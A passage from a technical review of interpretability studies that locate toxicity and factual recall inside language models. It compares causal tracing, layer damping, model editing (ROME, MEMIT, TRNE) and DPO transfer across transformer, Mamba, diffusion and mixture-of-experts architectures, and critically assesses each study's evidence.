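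Human ratings show the same pattern as the classifier's scores, but they are weak evidence. Two of the paper's authors rated texts for 60 prompts without knowing which method produced each one. The average toxicity rating was 0.240 for the original model, 0.203 after steering the heads with the most accurate probes, and 0.184 after steering the heads with the highest PNS scores. With 120 ratings per method, the two steering methods differ by about two ratings, while the raters disagreed on 13 per cent of the texts. The averages also don't quite fit 120 ratings of 0 or 1, which could give 0.233 or 0.242 but not 0.240.

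Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the selected heads to raise their PNS scores. Training 18 heads lowered toxicity to 0.2200 without steering. But this training is meant to concentrate information about toxicity in those heads, so even if they matter more after fine-tuning, that does not show that toxicity was originally located there.

### Damping layers that respond to toxic prompts

Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, compared layers and modules in five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their method Meow2X records average activations for toxic and neutral prompts and gives each layer the score

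S = ‖average for toxic prompts − average for neutral prompts‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences over all coordinates. While the model writes, Meow2X multiplies the outputs of the highest-scoring layers by a factor below 1. "Deactivation" applies this at full strength and "dampening" at half strength. Like DINM's distance, the score does not correct for layers that simply have larger activations.

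A second method, TRNE (Toxicity Reduction via Neuron Editing), selects layers where toxic inputs produce larger gradients than neutral ones, then edits a weight matrix:

W_new = W − α δ μᵀ / ‖μ‖²

Here μ is the average activation for toxic inputs and δ is the difference between the toxic and neutral averages (a tiny constant in the denominator is left out). As printed, the formula does not fit the second matrix of an MLP module, because δ has one number for each input of the matrix but the update needs one for each output.

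The edit has rank one, like ROME's, but it does not protect common inputs. According to the paper, neutral inputs pass through unchanged if they are perpendicular to μ, but averages over ordinary text usually point in similar directions. If the toxic average is (10, 1) and the neutral average is (10, 0), the neutral one receives 99 per cent of the correction.

#### The 25 per cent reduction

The paper's conclusion gives a mean reduction in toxicity of 25 per cent for deactivation and dampening. It is not entirely clear what this figure measures, because the prompts contain toxic language, but the two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and PolyGuard, judge whether the responses are unsafe in categories that include violence, hate and privacy violations. According to Beniwal and Singh, PolyGuard also penalises refusals and evasive answers. The two classifiers differed by 25 to 40 percentage points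 on the same unedited outputs and sometimes disagreed about whether an edit had helped.

One strong TRNE edit to Llama 3.2 cut PolyGuard's unsafe rate from 39.8 per cent to zero but raised perplexity from 22 to 9,297. The paper rightly attributes the zero to incoherent text. A gentler edit to TinyLlama's MLP modules lowered the rate from 44.6 to 29.8 per cent and raised perplexity only from 17.6 to 19.5. Deactivation caused severe damage in at least one case, raising Llama 3.2's perplexity from 13 to 135, so a mean that includes such cases could overstate the real improvement.

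The paper also concludes that "toxic knowledge is localized rather than distributed", because larger models responded better to intervention and changing the top five paths was enough for a substantial reduction. Neither reason establishes localisation. Damping five layers can also weaken a distributed behaviour, and comparing the result with the unmodified model does not show whether five random layers would have worked as well. The paper also reports that "toxicity is dispersed across components" and that precise localisation is difficult, which fits the results better. TRNE, for instance, selected both attention and MLP modules at similar depths within each model, early in TinyLlama but late in Llama 3.2.

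The neuron analysis does not support the claim either. Meow2X labels a neuron toxic if its difference is in the top 10 per cent for its layer, so it always finds a small set. Even if the differences followed a normal distribution, with no special neurons, the top tenth would contain about 26 per cent of the layer's total difference, so only a share well above that would suggest unusual concentration.

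### Where toxicity is visible and where it can be changed

Most of these methods choose a part of the model because its activations differ between two kinds of text, then intervene there. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the parts where toxicity is easiest to detect are also the best places to reduce it. They trained "lenses", small decoders that turn residual, attention or MLP activations into next-token predictions. They measured how many toxic words each lens predicted, then subtracted a toxic direction from activations at the same kinds of location.

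In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the top five attention heads carried about 35 per cent of the toxic signal detected in heads. But changing MLP outputs reduced toxicity the most, even though they showed the least of it. Changing MLP inputs, which showed a lot of toxicity, made the text more toxic.

The rank correlation between detection and effectiveness was −0.43 across only six types of component. Chance could easily produce such a value, so it is weak evidence of a general inverse relationship. But the contrast between MLP inputs and outputs shows that a component with a strong toxic signal is not necessarily a good place to intervene. DINM, CausalDetox and Meow2X all choose their targets using such signals.

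## How far the locations carry over to other models, languages and architectures

Another model could share a general pattern with GPT-2 XL, such as MLP modules in the first half of the network having the largest effect at the last token of the subject. It could also share an exact location, such as the MLP module of layer 17. An exact match was never likely for single neurons, because training starts from random weights and a neuron's number is arbitrary. For example, neuron 770 in layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium promotes swear words, but there is no reason to expect neuron 770 in any other model to do the same.

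### Other transformers

Besides GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on GPT-J (6 billion parameters), GPT-NeoX (20 billion) and smaller versions of GPT-2. The early site at the last subject token also appeared in these models, but early-layer attention had a larger role in some of them. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Meng and colleagues suggested that models with few layers may store facts in early attention modules.

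That study compared 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 CounterFact prompts that each model completes correctly. The models come from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, and include several Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. The number of layers did not explain the role of attention. GPT-2 Small and Medium, with 12 and 24 layers, showed no clear attention effect at the last subject token, while GPT-2 Large, with 36, did.

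When researchers added noise to the subject and restored module outputs, the early MLP modules had the largest effects in most GPT and Llama models. In Qwen2.5 and the DeepSeek models based on it, early attention also had large effects. According to the paper's abstract, attention contributes more than the MLP modules in these models, but according to its appendix, the two work jointly.

A version of the freezing test supports the opposite conclusion. The researchers froze either the attention or the MLP outputs at their corrupted values in the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

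| Model | Attention held corrupted | MLP held corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. The paper attributes this result to the test itself, arguing that information can bypass a blocked attention module. It then uses a knockout experiment adapted from Geva and colleagues, which cancels module outputs at the last subject token and counts how many top-ranked tokens relate to the subject. Blocking early attention lowered this count substantially in Qwen but not in GPT-2 XL.

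All three results fit a simpler account, in which early attention supplies information about the name and the MLP modules use it to recall facts. Restoring clean attention outputs would then help the MLP modules above, and removing them would leave those modules with little information to use. Freezing attention after restoring a clean state would have little effect, because that state already contains the information. The pattern also persisted for single-token subjects, where attention has no other parts of a name to collect, but the account could still hold because a token also attends to itself.

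In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that the main effect at the early site in Qwen2.5 7B came from MLP modules, with a secondary contribution from early attention. Editing the MLP modules of layers 7 to 10 gave the new answer for all 500 facts they tested. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* recommends that editing methods for Qwen target attention more than MLP modules, but it reports no edits. Park and Jo's results suggest that this change is unnecessary.

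The difference between the families may still be real. The DeepSeek models mostly behaved like the models they were built from, so the pattern seems to persist through further training. But not every model fit its family's pattern. In the knockout experiment, Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

The researchers looked for a cause in the models' designs but found none. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B both have larger MLP modules than Qwen2.5 1.5B, yet Llama relies on its MLP modules while both Qwen models show the attention pattern. The number of attention heads doesn't separate the families either, and both use the same variant of attention, in which several heads share some of their computations. Differences in training remain a possible cause, but outsiders cannot easily isolate them.

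### Mamba, which has no attention or MLP modules

Mamba is a language model that carries a running summary of the text from token to token. It has no standard attention or MLP modules, so the claim that MLP modules recall facts cannot apply to it literally. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) traced factual recall in Mamba 2.8B and compared it with Pythia 2.8B, a transformer of the same size.

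Each layer of Mamba adds one vector to the residual stream:

o = W_o (s ⊗ g)

Here s contains information from earlier tokens, g is a gate computed from the current token alone, and ⊗ multiplies them number by number. If s is (2, 3) and g is (1, 0), the product is (2, 0), so the gate keeps the first number and sets the second to zero. The matrix W_o then turns the product into the layer's output.

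The researchers swapped subjects instead of adding noise, for example replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in a prompt about the sport Jordan played. Across 400 facts, restoring hidden states had strong effects at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. These are the same two sites as in GPT-2 XL.

The separation of roles between modules carried over less well to Mamba. The state s had a strong effect only at the late site, like attention in a transformer, but nothing in Mamba acted only at the early site. The gate came closest, though its effects were very weak. In Pythia, by contrast, MLP outputs affected the early site and not the late one. Zhang and Nanda had found that swapping subjects flattened the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL. The Pythia result suggests that this flattening may not be general, although the two experiments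 used different facts and models.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also ran the freezing test on s, g and o. Freezing o did the most damage at the early site, which they take as a sign that W_o is important. Some of this result follows from the design, because o is computed from s and g, so freezing it blocks both of them.

Attention knockout was harder to adapt because the way Mamba mixes information from earlier tokens makes it impossible to cut the link between just two of them. The researchers instead stopped a token from passing information to any later token, ten layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject had its largest effect in the early to middle layers, where it cut the probability of the answer by up to half. Blocking the subject had one strong effect in the early layers, where the model puts the name together, and another around layers 43 to 48. The model therefore seems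 to pass on the relation before the completed subject, as Geva and colleagues had found in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

ROME can edit Mamba through any of three matrices in each layer, over a range of early and middle layers. On 2,000 CounterFact facts, W_o gave the best overall results. Edits to the gate's matrix failed abruptly at some middle layers, and edits to both matrices generalized poorly to paraphrases after about layer 43. Since ROME can succeed at places that do not store a fact, these results are better evidence of where Mamba can be changed than of where it stores facts.

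### Diffusion models, which read in both directions

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the early site comes from processing text from left to right, whatever the architecture, because a model can't recall facts about a name until it reaches the end of the name. They expect future models that predict text in this order to have the same site.

Masked diffusion models offer a way to test whether reading order explains why the early site falls on the last subject token. They start with an answer that is all blanks, predict all the blanks at once, fill in one or more, and repeat. Every token can attend to tokens on both sides, so even the first token of "Space Needle" can draw on the whole name. If reading order alone produced the early site, the last subject token should not stand out in these models.

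Park and Jo traced five diffusion language models and compared each with a similar left-to-right model. Four had their strongest early effect at the last subject token, mainly in early to middle MLP modules. Most of these four are weak evidence about the role of reading order. Dream and DiffuLLaMA may have inherited this location, because they start from the weights of the left-to-right models Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 respectively, and LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained version of LLaDA. But LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch as a diffusion model, so reading order cannot be the whole explanation.

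However, the effect is much weaker in LLaDA. For facts that the models gave a probability of 50 to 60 per cent, restoration at the early site recovered up to 76 per cent of the lost probability in Llama 3 8B but only 19 per cent in LLaDA. The figures for Qwen2.5 and Dream were 66 and 41 per cent. The diffusion models showed a weaker effect at every level of confidence, so differences in confidence do not explain the gap.

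Park and Jo conclude that recall is more spread out in diffusion models. This is plausible because several tokens of a name could each hold a complete description of the subject, and restoring one would leave the others corrupted. In DiffuGPT, the smallest of the five models, the trace peaked at the first subject token. Restoring all the subject's tokens together would show how much of the gap this duplication explains.

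Two other methods support the site that tracing found in LLaDA and Dream. One sets ten neighbouring MLP outputs to zero, and the other estimates their importance from gradients. Both ranked the layers much as tracing did, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, integrated gradients had failed to find the early site.

#### The same site, with different editing results

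Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to edit these models. Edits worked best at the last subject token, even in DiffuGPT. On 500 CounterFact facts, 91 per cent of edits produced the new answer in LLaDA and 97 per cent in Dream.

The best layers to edit were 1 to 4 in Llama 3, 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5, and 4 to 7 in both LLaDA and Dream. Dream began with Qwen2.5's weights, so further training of a single model may be enough to shift the best layers. The size of that shift is uncertain, because edits to Dream worked well over a broad range of layers. Tracing did not reliably predict the best layers. The rank correlation between tracing and editing results was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

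Most answers in CounterFact are a single token, so Park and Jo used a second dataset to test longer ones, with 200 facts for each answer length. The table shows how often the edited models produced the complete new answer.

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | | 100% | 97% | |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 87% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
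| 3 | 92% | 33% | 76% | 97% | 47% | 90% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 34% | 80% |

The failures occur because diffusion models fill in an answer in steps. To change Lionel Messi's club to "Inter Miami", the adapted method looks for a vector that makes the model predict both words while both are blank. Once the model has filled in "Inter", it has to predict "Miami" from a partly filled answer, and the edit was not optimised for that. In LLaDA, revealing one correct token made the rest of the answer wrong in 33 to 53 per cent of the cases that had been right before. One edit produced "dance" instead of "trance".

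The correction optimises the same vector on answers with randomly chosen tokens already filled in. It also uses more optimisation steps, but these account for less than half of the gain. For four-token answers in LLaDA, the extra steps alone raised success from 27 to 39 per cent, and the partly filled-in answers raised it to 73 per cent. The edited layers stayed the same, so a poor editing result doesn't necessarily mean the location is wrong.

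### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace the single MLP module in each layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, asked whether recall depends on one expert or on the group the router picks. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, and Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 2 of 8.

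They added noise to the subject but restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so the experiment tests the late site and does not show whether these models also have an early one. For each fact, they measured the logit difference between the correct answer and a false one. They chose a layer and an expert using 128 facts and tested the choice on another 128, a check that the 2022 traces did not include.

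To test one expert, they took its contribution in the clean run, subtracted its contribution in the corrupted run, and added the difference to the corrupted output. If an expert contributed (3, 1) in the clean run and (1, 1) in the corrupted run, the patch would add (2, 0).

In Qwen3, layer 44 of 48 had the largest effect, and restoring its whole output raised the logit difference by 0.90. Restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.46, about half as much and 0.40 more than other active experts in that layer. Patches taken from a different fact had no such benefit, so the expert was supplying something specific to each prompt. The effect was still modest, as the patch never made the correct answer the model's first choice.

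The expert's effect also varied between relations. It raised the logit difference by more than 0.8 for questions about citizenship, countries, headquarters, places of work and administrative regions, but by only 0.02 for musical and other genres. Each of these relations had only five to nine facts, so this is at most a hint that the expert may help with places rather than with facts in general.

Mixtral gave a different result. Layer 19 had an effect of 0.46, though layer 21 did slightly better on the test facts. The best single candidate was less effective than the other active expert. Restoring the pair the router had picked worked better than restoring other pairs. Lu and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the number of experts, since the models also differ in training and vocabulary.

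Some of the prompts may not require much recall. In the paper's example, the model has to complete "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" with "Virginia", which it could copy from the subject. The paper reports no edits.

### Tracing the relation instead of the subject

All these experiments corrupt the subject, so they reveal little about how a model processes the relation. Models seem to process some relations differently from others. In Mamba and Pythia, Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to replace the computation from the subject's state to the answer with a linear formula fitted to five examples. The formula gave the right answer more than half the time for only 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

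Li, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, traced relations directly by asking a GPT model how two things in a sentence are related. They report that MLP modules matter at the beginning and end of the prompt, and attention at its last token. They used ROME to edit the MLP module in layer 5 instead of layer 17. One edit changed the relation between an airport and Manchester from "place served by transport hub" to "member of political party".

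The editing results hardly support a special role for layer 5. Of 560 edits at layer 5, 41.07 per cent carried over to a paraphrase, compared with 40.71 per cent at layer 17, a difference of two items. The unedited model already scored 39.29 per cent.

The design also makes a clear answer unlikely. ROME computed its key at the word "relation" in questions that begin "what is the relation between". A left-to-right model has not yet processed the airport or Manchester by that word, so the key is practically the same for every question, and an edit there can't target one relation between two particular things. The experiments that block information between tokens are better evidence about relations, though they show only when the information moves.

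### Toxicity neurons in other languages

The factual traces above all used English prompts. For toxicity, Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested whether training a model to be less toxic in one language also affects its toxicity in others. They trained multilingual models with DPO on Lee and colleagues' English preference pairs, then measured toxicity in 17 languages. They generated 25 continuations of every prompt with each model, and the table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

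| Model | Before DPO | After DPO in English |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The Llama and Aya models may have improved less because the researchers trained less than 2 per cent of their parameters. Perplexity rose in every model, for example from 18.7 to 23.7 in mGPT.

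To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues used English data to find candidate neurons, then tested them in other languages. They report that the neurons' key vectors respond to toxic prompts in several languages and that their value vectors promote toxic words in several languages. If a neuron responds to an insult in Spanish as well as in English, training in English that makes it less active should also reduce toxicity in Spanish.

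The fall in toxicity is strong evidence that the languages share something inside the model, but weaker evidence that they share these neurons. In the models that Yang and colleagues studied, the neurons closest to a toxicity probe accounted for at most a quarter of DPO's effect. The languages could instead share a direction in the residual stream that thousands of neurons contribute to. Applying the same patching test in each language would distinguish between the two explanations.

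DPO also transferred unevenly across languages, and in mGPT it reduced toxicity least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the model represents these languages less like English. In support, they found that DPO transferred better to languages in which the model could more reliably match sentences with their English translations.

Transfer may also depend on the behaviour. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models in English to refuse malicious instructions carried over poorly to other languages.

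### Toxicity sites in other model families

The layers linked to toxicity vary more between models than the early site for facts does. Beniwal and Singh's gradient-based method selected modules between layers 0 and 6 in TinyLlama, but between layers 19 and 23 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. Their activation-based method found the strongest signals for Qwen2.5 1.5B in MLP layers 1 to 5, and high scores in the last layers too. They write in their abstract that toxicity is disproportionately in early MLP layers, which does not fit the result for Llama 3.2 3B.

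The effect of module type was a little more consistent across the two models. Editing MLP modules lowered the rate of unsafe responses by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama 3.2, while editing attention modules raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points, respectively. The classifier also penalises refusals, so the increases may not mean the text became more toxic.

Part of the variation comes from the methods. When Ganguli and Moraffah patched harmful requests, late MLP modules had the largest effects in both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. This need not contradict Beniwal and Singh's finding of early layers in Qwen2.5, because they tested where the model reacts to toxic wording, while Ganguli and Moraffah tested where it forms its answer to a request. But when studies differ in method and behaviour as well as model, we can't tell how much of the difference in their results is due to the model.

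### Model size and closed models

The largest models in these studies are Mixtral 8x7B, with about 47 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 30 billion, though both use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest model with a traced early site is GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters. None of the studies in this section examined a closed model, because the methods require access to a model's activations or weights. A developer can apply such methods to its own models, as Google DeepMind did when it studied self-repair in Chinchilla, which has unreleased weights.

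The table compares the evidence for each type of model.

| Model type | Traced site | Method | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX | Last subject token, early to middle MLP modules | Noise and restoration, freezing, ROME | Strong for the average pattern, weak for an exact layer |
| Llama | Last subject token, early MLP modules | Noise and restoration, freezing, knockout | Fairly strong, with one exception in the knockout test |
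| Qwen2.5 and models based on it | Last subject token, early MLP modules and some early attention | Noise and restoration, freezing, knockout, MEMIT | Fairly strong for the token, mixed for the role of attention |
| Mamba | Last subject token, early to middle layers, no specialised module | Swapped subjects, freezing, ROME | Moderate, from one model |
| Masked diffusion | Last subject token in four of five models, early to middle MLP modules | Noise and restoration, gradients, knockout, MEMIT | Moderate, with much weaker effects |
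| Mixture of experts | Last token of the prompt, layer 44 in Qwen3 and around layer 19 in Mixtral | Patching of layers and experts | Moderate for the layers, untested for the early site |
| GPT, relation traced | MLP modules at the start and end of the prompt | Relation tracing, ROME at layer 5 | Very weak |
| Multilingual models, toxicity | MLP neurons shared between languages | DPO in English, neuron analysis | Strong for the transfer, moderate for the neurons |
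| Models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, toxicity | Early or late layers, depending on the model | Differences in activations and gradients | Weak |
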